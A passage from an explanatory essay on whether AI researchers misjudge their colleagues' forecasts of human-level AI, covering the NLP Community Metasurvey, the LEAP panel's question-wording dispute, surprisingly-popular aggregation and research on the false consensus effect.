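If researchers know roughly where they stand, the answer "not much" should be common among those whose forecasts fall in the middle fifth and rare among those at either end. This result would refute the claim that researchers wrongly think they are typical, even if they disagree about how many years count as "not much". That disagreement would blur the pattern, but it would still peak in the middle. Researchers could still underestimate how widely forecasts vary, as Grace originally suggested.

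False consensus would produce percentages closer to those in the second column. A researcher with a very late date who says "not much" must think the typical date is late, and one with a very early date who says so must think it is early. If both give this answer as often as people in the middle, their beliefs about the field follow their own opinions. Loose use of language could not easily explain this. Since 56% chose a stronger answer, "not much" does not cover everybody, so researchers who knew their position should choose it less often the further they are from the middle.

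The last column shows a mistake that the whole field shares. If everyone had read company leaders' forecasts in the news and come to believe that the typical researcher expects HLMI within ten years, people with early forecasts would think that they fit in, and people in the middle would often think that they do not. This would be pluralistic ignorance if most researchers made the same mistake. It might not show up in a table of totals that grouped early and late forecasters together as "far from typical", so the analysis has to keep them apart.

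The 2023 survey should have enough data to tell these patterns apart. It got usable answers about HLMI from 1,714 people and about FAOL from 774. If AI Impacts assigned the disagreement question independently of whether people were asked about HLMI or FAOL, about 460 of the 671 people who answered it also gave an HLMI forecast, or about 90 in each fifth. The margin of error for each fifth would be around ten percentage points. The gap between 15% and 44% in the outer fifths is almost three times as large.

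A result between the first two columns would be harder to interpret. If 33% of the people at each end said "not much", compared with 54% in the middle, those at the ends might tend somewhat to assume that others agree with them, or they might know their position but differ widely in what they mean by "not much". Careless answers could also explain a completely flat result. People who tick boxes at random choose "not much" equally often at every point in the ranking, but their answers are not evidence that their own opinions distort their picture of the field.

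If late forecasters who reported a disagreement mostly wrote in their explanations that their colleagues were too optimistic about progress, they at least knew that their own forecasts were later than most. A stricter test of false consensus needs a number from each respondent, such as their guess of the year the typical researcher would name for a 50% chance of HLMI. Analysts could then compare the guesses of early and late forecasters with each other and with the real median, without having to decide what "not much" means.

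## How well AI researchers predict their colleagues' answers

If a researcher says she disagrees "not much" with the typical AI researcher, nobody can check her claim, because "not much" is too vague. If she predicts that 60% of her colleagues will agree with a statement and 20% do, she is wrong by 40 percentage points. A metasurvey can measure such errors, and researchers can learn more from it if respondents also state their own views.

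In May 2016, while Grace's group was still sending out its first questionnaire, *Metasurvey* (Grace, 2016) invited readers of the AI Impacts blog to guess the median answers. These readers were not necessarily AI researchers. Six years later, a team working on language technology asked researchers for both their own opinions and their predictions of their colleagues' answers.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

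In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey from May to June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and modelled it on a similar survey of philosophers. They targeted everyone with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these 6,323 people, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey.

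Respondents marked each of 32 contested statements "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral answer, so people with a slight leaning had to pick a side, although they could say that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little about it. They also predicted what share of the target group would agree, weakly or fully, by choosing one of five 20-point bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. To average the predictions, Michael and colleagues counted each band as its midpoint, so "40–60%" became 50%.

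The table gives the results for a statement about scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power) and the four statements about AGI and major risks. The last column shows what the average prediction would have been if everyone had chosen the correct band.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction | Average if all chose the correct band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | 10% |
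| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 50% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | 30% |

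The statement about scaling produced the largest error in the survey. At least 45% of respondents must have chosen the wrong band, because a smaller share could not have raised the average from 10% to 47%, even if they had all picked 80–100%. A separate question suggests a similar mistake. A third of respondents said the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. This was the most popular answer, but only 12% had expected it to be. According to the 2022 preprint of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, respondents had thought hardware and data scaling would come first.

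Respondents predicted their colleagues' views on AGI much more accurately. The average prediction was within two points of the truth for three of the four statements, and Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers know the importance of AGI is controversial. But the match partly reflects luck. If everyone had known that 57% regarded recent models as steps towards AGI, they would all have chosen the 40–60% band, and the average prediction would have been 50%. It reached 57% only because some people chose a band that was too high. At least one respondent in six must have been wrong, and many more could have been, because guesses that are too high and too low cancel out in an average.

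People who have no idea what their colleagues think may also guess near the middle. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility, and their figures fit it fairly well. Across the 32 statements, actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%, while average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%. When opinion is split, people who guess near the middle will look well informed. The catastrophe statement is better evidence of real knowledge than the two statements with 57% and 58% agreement, because its average prediction and actual agreement were both well below half.

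The same tendency might explain some of the error on scaling, since the average prediction of 47% is about what we would see if every respondent was unsure and guessed half. But Michael and colleagues note that these predictions varied a lot, so many respondents must have had a more definite view.

Another possible explanation is that the sample was unusual, which would make the predictions better than they look. Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. If industry researchers have more faith in scaling, and respondents pictured a field with more of them than the sample had, the share who agree in that field might have been closer to the predicted 47%. This is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Even if everyone who agreed had worked in industry, only about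 77% of industry respondents would have agreed, and industry researchers would have to make up about 60% of the field for the average prediction to be right.

None of the 32 statements required researchers to estimate a date. A researcher could call AGI a significant priority while expecting it in 2035 or in 2085, so we can infer little about colleagues' timelines from how many of them agree. The answers are also more than four years old. Michael and colleagues published them in 2023, after GPT-4 had come out, and were already wondering how much opinion had changed.

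### Shared mistakes and bias towards one's own view

Of the respondents who took a side on scaling, 83% rejected the statement, but the average prediction implied that only 53% would. In the everyday sense of false consensus, people overestimate how many others share their view. Most respondents seem to have done the opposite, and some arithmetic confirms it. Suppose that the 17% who agreed with the statement all chose the highest band, which counts as 90%. For the overall average to be 47%, the average prediction among the people who disagreed must have been

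(47 − 0.17 × 90) / 0.83 ≈ 38%

So even on the assumption most favourable to them, the people who rejected the statement thought it was more than twice as popular as it was. (The calculation treats those who took a side and those who made predictions as the same people, which is only roughly true.)

This is a mild case of pluralistic ignorance. The strict definition requires people to believe that most others hold a different view from their own. The average respondent predicted that 47% would accept the statement, just short of a majority, but almost five times as many rejected it as accepted it. Only respondents who rejected the statement and predicted that more than half would accept it meet the strict definition.

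A mistake shared by the whole field is different from a bias towards one's own view, and detecting each one requires a different comparison. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 researchers agree with a statement, the other 80 disagree, and everyone guesses what percentage agrees.

| What happens in the field | Average guess of the 20 who agree | Average guess of the 80 who disagree | Average guess of all 100 | Error of the overall average | Gap between the camps |
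|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes the same mistake | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Each camp leans towards its own view | 60% | 10% | 20% | 0 points | 50 points |
| Both | 70% | 45% | 50% | 30 points | 25 points |

An analyst can find a shared mistake by comparing the field's average guess with the true figure. Finding a false consensus effect requires only a comparison between the guesses of people who agree with a view and those of people who disagree. Either comparison can show no difference while the other shows a large one. In the middle row, the field's average guess matches the true figure even though the two camps' guesses are 50 points apart.

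Michael and colleagues compare the average guess with the true figure. They correlate respondents' opinions with one another and with facts such as gender and employer, but not with respondents' guesses. The scaling result could therefore come from a field like the one in the first row or the one in the last row.

The predictions about AGI could also be accurate on average despite a large false consensus effect. Suppose that the 57% who saw recent models as steps towards AGI guessed, on average, that 70% of the field shared that view, while the other 43% guessed that 40% did. The overall average would be 57%, as in the survey, but the two camps' estimates would differ by 30 percentage points. Anyone with the individual responses could check this by averaging each camp's predictions separately.

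### The LEAP panel's forecasts of its own judgment

In the first survey of its LEAP panel, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what other experts would say about AI progress. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match for reality.

The full scenario descriptions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* take up about three pages and cover topics from novels to dishwashing, but software shows the differences clearly. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it. The institute plans to survey the panel, or a similar group of experts, in December 2030 and score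 the forecasts against the result.

The 23% mentioned earlier is the share of panelists that experts, on average, predicted would choose the rapid scenario. They predicted 28% for the slow scenario and 49% for the moderate one. The institute's announcement and its November 2025 report both at first gave the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post published within days, objected that the report presented predicted percentages of panelists as probabilities.

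*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives the fullest account of the problem. The institute could have asked experts how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, or what share of the panel will choose "rapid". It asked for the share. Before the correction, however, the report's main text described the results as if the institute had asked for the likelihood of rapid progress, and a footnote described a question about the likelihood that the panel would choose "rapid".

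How likely an expert thinks rapid progress is can be quite different from how likely they think the panel is to choose "rapid". In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it if progress isn't. Based on these estimates, the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

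Shares of the panel work in a similar way. Let p be the expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it did not. The share the expert should expect is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Three experts with different beliefs about AI could all correctly answer 23%, as these invented figures show.

| Probability of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not (b) | Expected share |
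|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 23% |

Only the expert in the middle row, who trusts the panel completely, gives an answer equal to his or her own probability. We can't work out p from the others' answers without knowing what they think of the panel. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* made the same point with an election, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% chance of winning.

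The best answer also depends on how the institute scores the forecasts. According to titotal, it uses the squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer. If it used the absolute error, the expert in the top row should say 20% instead of 23%, because the expert expects a share of 20% in 19 cases out of 20.

Probably few panelists thought about it this carefully. One of them, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted misreading the question, and titotal reasonably suspects that others did too, since the report also mixes up the different versions. Meta-questions seem easy to misread in general. When Michael and colleagues asked respondents to rank the likely sources of future advances by popularity, 20% put "Other" first. Hardly anyone had chosen that answer, so the investigators assumed that these respondents had ranked the list backwards and corrected for this by reversing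 their rankings.

The institute corrected the wording in its report and announcement but defended the question. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could objectively score a direct forecast of rapid progress, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his peers' answers separates his own view from the panel's, and researchers can reward him for accuracy.

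titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable, but replied that one question can't separate a person's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel. The formula supports titotal here, because a single answer cannot reveal three unknown numbers. Karger's other complaint was that the critics had exaggerated the importance of the error, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. That also seems fair, and titotal did not claim that the mistake undermined the report as a whole.

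Even with the right wording, the 23% is weak evidence of whether experts know each other's views today, because it is a prediction of judgments the panelists will not make until 2030. If 60% of them choose "rapid" that December, the experts who predicted 23% may have been wrong about AI rather than about their colleagues' current views.

titotal suggests asking experts for their own probabilities first, then for the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with them if they turned out to be right. This would separate most of what the original question ran together. A test of what experts know about their colleagues now would need one more question, such as what probability of rapid progress the median panelist has just given. The institute could score those answers as soon as the survey closed.

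The Forecasting Research Institute asked a clearer question about AGI in April and May 2026. Experts gave the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which should be hard to mistake for a share of the panel. However, an expert who is certain that AGI will arrive might still answer 80% because they are unsure whether the others will admit it.

### Using predictions about other people to score forecasts

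Forecasters usually receive a score once the outcome is known, which could take decades for a question about 2060. Reciprocal scoring instead rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts, so the organisers can pay out the rewards the same day. Suppose that two separate groups estimate the chance that HLMI will exist by 2060, and the second group's median is 60%. A member of the first group who said 55% is off by 5 points, for a squared error of 25, while a member who said 90% is off by 30 points, for a squared error of 900.

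This works well if forecasters believe that the other group is careful and has roughly the same information, because their best guess at that group's median is then their own estimate of the truth. False beliefs about the other group distort the answers. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2060, but thinks that colleagues expect it in 2035, would expect to score best by answering 2035. If most of the field shared this mistaken belief, both groups would answer 2035 and earn excellent scores, and the organisers would report an early date that few of the forecasters believed.

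In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a different use for people's predictions about others' answers. Their method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that more people give than the group predicted. Michael and colleagues explain that this method identifies correct answers better than a majority vote when only a minority knows the facts.

Suppose that a hundred people are answering the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is no, because the capital is Canberra, but 65 of them say yes. Those 65 have no reason to expect much disagreement, and predict on average that 90% will say yes. The 35 who know about Canberra also know that it is a common mistake, and predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

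0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 75 ≈ 85%

Only 65% answer yes, fewer than the group predicted. The other 35% answer no, compared with a prediction of about 15%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. It is also correct, even though most people answered yes.

In the metasurvey, the rule would favor rejecting the statement about scaling, because 83% of respondents rejected it against a predicted 53%. Michael and colleagues warn against treating surprisingly popular answers as true, citing studies that tested the rule on future events and found positive but more mixed results.

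The rule is also less useful when people guess near the middle. If a group predicts an even split on every question, the majority answer will always be more popular than predicted, so the rule will pick the same answer as a simple majority vote. The metasurvey's results come close to this, since the surprisingly popular answer differed from the majority's on only three of the 32 statements. One of the three was that governments should regulate NLP, which 41% agreed with, compared with an average prediction of 35%.

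For AI timelines, the rule would help if a minority of researchers knew something important and knew that most of their colleagues did not. People who have worked with an unreleased system might be in that position. But a minority with a mistaken theory may be just as aware that few others believe it. If the 35 people in the Sydney example had been wrong but made the same predictions, the rule would still have selected their answer.

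## The false consensus effect and when it is an error

For decades, psychologists have found that people on opposite sides of a question almost always give different estimates of how common each view is. This is not clearly bad reasoning, because a person's own view is some evidence of what similar people think.

### The sandwich-board experiment

In the last of their four studies, Ross and colleagues asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of the students and "Repent" for the other half. The students had volunteered for a study of "communication techniques" and could refuse without losing their course credit. Each student privately accepted or refused, then estimated what percentage of students would accept.

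| Sign | Share who accepted | Average estimate of those who accepted | Average estimate of those who refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 points |
| Repent | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 points |
| Both signs | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 points |

For both signs, the students who accepted and those who refused each thought that most students would do as they had done. Across both signs, students who accepted estimated the acceptance rate to within about two points, while those who refused put it 27 points too low. The students who accepted "Eat at Joe's" even underestimated how many others would accept. They contributed to a false consensus effect only because the students who refused gave an even lower estimate.

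Another 104 students only read a description of the request and said what they would do. The gap between their estimates was 31 points, so the effect does not depend on whether the choice is real or imaginary. The gap was smaller in the first study, averaging 17 points across four stories. Each of the 320 students in that study read one story. In one, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, who then asks to use the recording in a television commercial. In another, a driver must decide whether to pay a speeding fine or contest it.

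The remaining study is the closest to a survey about AI timelines because some of its questions were about the future. Eighty students classified themselves on 34 usable items and estimated how other college students would answer. On 32 items, students who chose an answer thought it was more common than other students did, although only 17 of these differences passed even a lenient statistical test. The gaps were largest for predictions about world events. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63% of college students shared that expectation, while students who did not expect it estimated 35%. For everyday activities, such as playing tennis or watching television, the gap averaged about three percentage points.

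### How large and reliable the effect is

In 1985 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests of the effect from 23 studies and found a moderate effect overall, as Zubrod and colleagues report. The average correlation between people's own choices and their estimates was 0.31, so their choices accounted for roughly a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in their estimates.

The size of the effect also depends on the procedure. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) reports that earlier studies found smaller effects when people judged a very broad group, answered many questions, or stated their own view before estimating other people's. AI Impacts asks respondents for their own forecasts first, so if anything its survey should produce a smaller effect than an experiment that reverses the order.

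The effect has held up in a much larger test than the original. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated two of the four stories with new participants around the world. Among 7,205 people who read the supermarket story, those who would give permission estimated that 69% of others would too, while those who would refuse put the figure at 43%. Among 7,827 people who read about the speeding fine, the estimates were 72% and 49%. Both effects were slightly larger than in 1977. This was unusual for the project, which tried to replicate 28 findings from psychology. Only 15 replicated by the usual standard, and the median effect shrank to a quarter of its original size.

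It is still unclear how much of this consistency comes from asking the question the same way each time. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as smoking and belief in God. They randomly assigned people to estimate how many Americans had each characteristic, how many did not, or both. Most earlier experiments had used only the first or the third version. When people with and without a characteristic each estimated only the size of their own group, the effect shrank, and for several characteristics it reversed, which psychologists call false uniqueness.

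Galesic and colleagues suggest that when people estimate the size of a group, they search their memory for acquaintances who belong to it and fail to recall all of them. Imagine that half of everyone's colleagues expect HLMI by 2045, and that people recall only 80% of the colleagues they are trying to count. A researcher who expects HLMI by 2045 and estimates how many colleagues agree will say 40%. A researcher who expects it later and estimates how many colleagues agree will also say 40%, which implies that the other 60% expect it by 2045. The second researcher then seems to think the 2045 view is more common than the first does, although both know the same mix of people. A survey of AI researchers could avoid this problem by asking everyone to estimate the shares on both sides.

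### Why the two camps give different estimates

People usually mix with others who resemble them. Ross and colleagues point out that this gives each camp a biased sample, even if its members describe that sample accurately. Galesic and colleagues also asked participants to estimate how common each characteristic was among the adults they had met in person at least twice that year. The differences between the camps' social circles correlated strongly (0.89) with the differences between their estimates for the whole country. This correlation could overstate the influence of acquaintances, because people may also project their views onto friends whose opinions they don't know. But there is also experimental evidence from a 2021 study, described by Zubrod and colleagues, in which Luzsa and Mayr showed people news feeds that agreed with them. Participants then overestimated public support for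 their own views, though those who were very interested in the topic were more sceptical of what the feed implied. This explanation applies to AI timelines because researchers learn what other people forecast mainly from the colleagues they talk to and read.

A person's own opinion is also easier to call to mind than anyone else's. Someone who has just entered an HLMI forecast in a survey already has that date in mind when the next question asks about the typical researcher. Krueger and Clement doubt that this explains much. They asked 97 students whether they agreed that "criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and how many people would agree. They also showed each student another person's answer, supposedly drawn at random, and asked what that person would estimate. Students expected a person who agreed to give an estimate about 18 points higher than one who disagreed, so they had clearly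 taken in the answer. But when students made their own estimates again, the other person's answer shifted the average estimate by only 10 points, while their own answer shifted it by 21. Krueger and Clement acknowledge that an anonymous stranger may be a poor test, because a well-known individual would be easier to keep in mind.

Another possible cause is that people think their choice reflects the facts. A researcher who believes that the trend in AI capabilities points to 2035 will expect other competent people who have seen the trend to say something similar. If a colleague says 2080, the researcher may attribute the difference to the colleague's temperament rather than to the evidence. Students in the sandwich-board experiment reacted in roughly this way when they rated the personalities of two earlier participants, one who had supposedly worn the board and one who had refused. Students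 who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer than about the other refuser, while students who had accepted found the two about equally revealing. However, these ratings don't show whether students first believed that a choice was rare or that it revealed character. Ross and colleagues thought that a choice might seem to reveal someone's character because people consider it rare.

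This explanation fits forecasts better than it fits willingness to wear a sandwich board, because only the forecast is a claim about facts. It would also explain the large gaps Ross and colleagues found for predictions of world events, though they didn't design the study to test it.

People may also interpret the same question differently without realising it. In *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, Gilovich (1990) found that the effect was larger on items that people could interpret in more ways. It was also larger among people given a general version of a question than among those given a specific version. In two further studies, people who made different choices had interpreted the options differently, and people tended to choose alike when he led them to interpret the options in the same way.

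This could happen with HLMI. One researcher reads "every task" and thinks of office work, so she gives an early date and assumes that her colleagues picture the same thing and would answer as she does. Another thinks of plumbing and nursing, gives a late date, and makes the same assumption. Each may be right about how colleagues would answer if they shared the same interpretation. A question about a specific task, such as folding laundry, should therefore produce less false consensus than one about HLMI. AI Impacts could test this by asking researchers to guess their colleagues' answers to both.

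There is weaker evidence that people exaggerate agreement because they want support. Krueger and Clement cite experiments in which threatening people's self-esteem could strengthen the effect. But if people mainly wanted to make their own choices look normal, the effect should be stronger when they choose before estimating how many others agree. Zubrod and colleagues report that Mullen's meta-analysis found no support for this prediction. Krueger and Clement also asked students how socially desirable it was to agree with each of 40 statements, and the effect was just as large after they controlled for the answers. Such motives could also push researchers' estimates in either direction. Someone who has staked a career on short timelines might want to believe that others agree, while someone who takes pride in seeing what others miss might prefer to think the view is rare.

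All five explanations assume that a person's own view affects their estimate of other people's views, but the estimate could instead affect the person's own view. A researcher who has never thought much about HLMI might hear that most people in the field expect it around 2040 and adopt that date. Their own date would then match the one they think is typical without any projection. Krueger and Clement mention some evidence against this as a general explanation. Kidney patients whose transplants had succeeded gave higher estimates of the success rate than patients whose transplants had failed, and they had not chosen their results to fit in. People can adopt opinions from others, though, so this process may matter more for AI timelines than it did in these experiments.

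### One's own view as evidence

People make a mistake if they draw conclusions from a biased sample or misread a question, but the gap between the two camps does not itself prove that anyone has made one. Stephen Hoch in 1987 and Robyn Dawes in 1989 argued that people should use their own views when they estimate other people's. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) therefore use "projection" for any inference from oneself that makes another person seem more likely to be similar, whether or not the inference is rational.

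Let p be the share of AI researchers who expect HLMI by 2045. Ada expects it by then and Esther does not. Suppose neither has any other information about the field, so before considering her own view, each regards every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior).

Ada can treat herself as one researcher drawn at random. If the true share is p, the chance that a random researcher holds the early view is also p. By Bayes's rule, the fact that she holds it makes each value of p more or less plausible in proportion to p itself. The density over possible shares changes from 1 to 2p, where the 2 makes the total probability come to 1. The share she should expect is

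∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

The chance that a random researcher does not hold the early view is 1 − p, so Esther's density becomes 2(1 − p), and the share she should expect is

∫₀¹ p × 2(1 − p) dp = 1/3

Ada and Esther disagree by 33 percentage points because they started with different evidence. At least one of their estimates must be inaccurate, but both of them reasoned perfectly. The gap between them is larger than the 29 points in the sandwich-board experiment. Dawes re-examined the data from Ross and colleagues and argued that the students had been right to think their own choices were common.

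Hoch argued that people can estimate others' opinions more accurately by assuming that others agree with them. If 70% of a field holds an opinion and every member assumes that most colleagues agree with them, 70% will be right and the other 30%, reasoning the same way, will be wrong. Someone with no other information who makes this assumption on many questions will be right more often than wrong, because most people are usually in the majority.

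This defence becomes weaker as people learn more about each other. Suppose Ada and Esther both learn the views of the same k colleagues, drawn at random, and that j of them hold the early view. With a uniform prior, the expected share after any number of draws is the number of early views plus 1, divided by the number of draws plus 2. Ada has k + 1 draws including herself, of which j + 1 are early. Esther also has k + 1 draws, of which j are early. Their estimates should therefore be

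Ada: (j + 2) / (k + 3)

Esther: (j + 1) / (k + 3)

The difference is 1/(k + 3), whatever the colleagues say. It is 33 points when k is 0, 17 points when k is 3 and about 4 points when k is 20. If the estimates of people who know the views of 20 randomly chosen colleagues still differ by 20 or 30 points, they are giving their own opinions too much weight.

The calculation depends on what the two researchers knew at the start. If they already knew that the share was between 20% and 80%, with every value equally likely, Ada should expect 56% and Esther 44%. A gap of 33 points would then be much too large, even before they had asked anyone. The calculation also assumes that the colleagues are a random sample. Twenty people from Ada's own laboratory may all have learned the same way of thinking about AI, and treating them as 20 independent draws would make her too confident that the field agrees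 with her.

### The same argument for dates

The disagreement question is about distance from a typical date, so this version of the argument uses dates instead of two camps. Assume again that researchers' waits for HLMI are log-normal, and let the logarithms of those waits have mean μ and standard deviation s, which measures the spread of forecasts. Converting μ back to years gives the field's median wait.

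A researcher doesn't know μ, but has some idea of it from talking and reading. Before considering her own forecast, her best guess is m, with a standard deviation of t. Her own forecast, x, is one more draw from the field. The best estimate of μ combines the two, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

(m/t² + x/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²) = m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (x − m)

The researcher should therefore move her estimate from m towards her own forecast by a fraction t²/(t² + s²). If she knows little about the field, t is large and she should give her own forecast a lot of weight. If she thinks forecasts vary widely, s is large and any single forecast, including hers, is weak evidence about the middle.

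For example, suppose that two researchers both start with a best guess of 20 years for the typical wait, and that t is 0.5, so each is about two-thirds sure that the typical wait is between 12 and 33 years. One personally expects HLMI in 5 years and the other in 60. The table shows what each should conclude if s is 1, which is about right for the 2023 survey answers, and what each will conclude if they mistakenly believe that s is 0.5. If they make that mistake, they will expect the middle 70% of forecasts to run from 12 to 34 years, rather than from 7 to 56.

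| Own forecast | Believed spread (s) | Weight on own forecast | Estimate of the typical wait | Distance from own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 20% | 15 years | 10 years |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 50% | 10 years | 5 years |
| 60 years | 1 | 20% | 25 years | 35 years |
| 60 years | 0.5 | 50% | 35 years | 25 years |

Even if the two researchers assume the correct spread, they disagree by ten years about what the typical researcher thinks, and neither has reasoned badly. If they underestimate the spread, they disagree by 25 years, and both place themselves closer to the middle than they should. Grace's remark that researchers don't know how much forecasts vary among them could therefore help explain why so many report little disagreement, even if they all update correctly on their own opinions.

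A forecast can seem closer to the middle in years without seeming closer in rank. With the correct spread, the researcher who expects to wait 60 years should think her forecast is later than about 81% of the field. If she believes that s is 0.5, she will think it is later than about 86%. Her forecast then seems nearer to the typical one, but she also thinks that fewer people are as far from it as she is. The argument therefore predicts more answers of "not much" only if respondents think about the number of years between forecasts, which is the more natural reading of a question about how much they disagree.

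Learning other people's dates has much the same effect here as it did with the two camps. If both researchers know s and hear the forecasts of 20 randomly chosen colleagues, the weight each puts on her own forecast falls from 20% to 4%. Their estimates of the typical wait should then differ by only about 10%, or two years if the typical wait is 20 years. A researcher who has seen a large survey has even less reason to rely on her own date, though she may suspect that the survey missed people like her.

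### Whether people give their own view the right weight

Krueger and Clement tested whether the gap between the camps' estimates shrinks as it should. They described the sandwich-board experiment to 222 students and asked them to estimate how many of the original participants had agreed to wear the sign. The students then estimated again after imagining that they had met one participant who had agreed, and did the same for samples of three and 20 who had all agreed. The students also said whether they would have worn the board themselves.

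| Number of participants they imagined meeting | Gap expected from Bayes's rule with a uniform prior | Gap between the two camps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 17 points | 17 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 15 points |

At the start, the gap was smaller than the uniform prior allows, so it was not an error by Dawes's standard. But it hardly changed as the sample grew, and by the end it was more than three times as large as it should have been.

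The students made an even larger mistake about everybody else. After hearing about 20 people who had all agreed, both groups should have expected more than 90% of participants to agree. On average, the students who would have worn the board estimated 67% and the others estimated 52%. People are often too cautious when they generalize from samples. Another 97 students imagined drawing 20 blue chips in a row from an urn with an unknown mixture of blue and red. They estimated that 84% of the chips were blue, when the right answer was about 95%, so they were also too cautious, but much less so than the students who made estimates about people.

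The students may also have doubted the story, since it is hard to believe that 20 out of 20 strangers agreed to walk around with a sign that says "Repent", and they had no financial incentive to take it seriously. Engelmann and Strobel (2000), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, avoided both problems by using real choices and paying people for their estimates. In each session, 16 people chose between two options. According to *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*, each participant learned what four of the others had chosen and then predicted the choices of the remaining 11. Participants did not give their own choice more weight than the others' choices, and overall they gave it too little.

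In a second experiment in *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) made participants put in a little effort to find out what the others had chosen, and the effect reappeared. Most participants seemed to ignore useful information unless it arrived "on a silver platter". Engelmann and Strobel concluded that the problem lay in how people process information, not in any special attachment to their own opinions.

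AI researchers are closer to the people in the second experiment. The answers of thousands of their colleagues are public, but a researcher who wants the typical HLMI forecast has to look it up and decide which of several dates to use. Having to make a small effort was enough to bring the effect back in a laboratory, where people had nothing else to do, so many busy researchers probably rely on their own forecasts and whatever they happen to have heard.

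### The test for a truly false consensus

Comparing a gap with Bayes's rule requires an assumption about what people knew beforehand, which nobody knows outside the laboratory. Krueger and Clement's main test avoids this problem by using many questions and comparing people's estimates with the true figures. It measures whether each person's estimates are too high on the statements they agree with, relative to the statements they reject.

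If someone gives their own answers the right weight when estimating what others think, they will sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, but their answers won't help predict which. If they give their own answers too much weight, they will tend to overestimate how many people share them. Krueger and Clement call this the truly false consensus effect and measure it as the correlation between a person's answers and their errors.

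Their example is a filmgoer who likes actors A, B and C but dislikes D. In fact, 70% of people like A, 70% like B, 30% like C and 30% like D. The filmgoer could make bold or cautious guesses about these percentages.

| Actor | Filmgoer's opinion | True share who like the actor | Bold guess (error) | Cautious guess (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Likes | 70% | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
| B | Likes | 70% | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
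| C | Likes | 30% | 80% (+50) | 60% (+30) |
| D | Dislikes | 30% | 20% (−10) | 40% (+10) |

In both cases the filmgoer projects, guessing that A, B and C are more popular than D. The correlation between opinions and errors is 0.66 for the bold guesses, which means the filmgoer relied too much on personal taste. It is −0.17 for the cautious guesses, which means the filmgoer relied on it slightly too little. The ordinary method of comparing people who like an actor with people who don't would miss this distinction.

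Krueger and Clement gave the test to 122 students at Brown University. The students first said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated what percentage of people would agree. On all 40 statements, those who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who did not, although only 19 of the differences were clearly larger than chance. The average correlation between students' own answers and their estimates was 0.35. The correlation between their answers and their errors was lower, at 0.16, but still clearly above zero, so only part of the projection was justified.

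The same data also support Hoch. The students' estimates correlated only slightly with the true percentages (0.07), and even this correlation disappeared when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. Without projection, the students would have had almost no idea which statements were popular.

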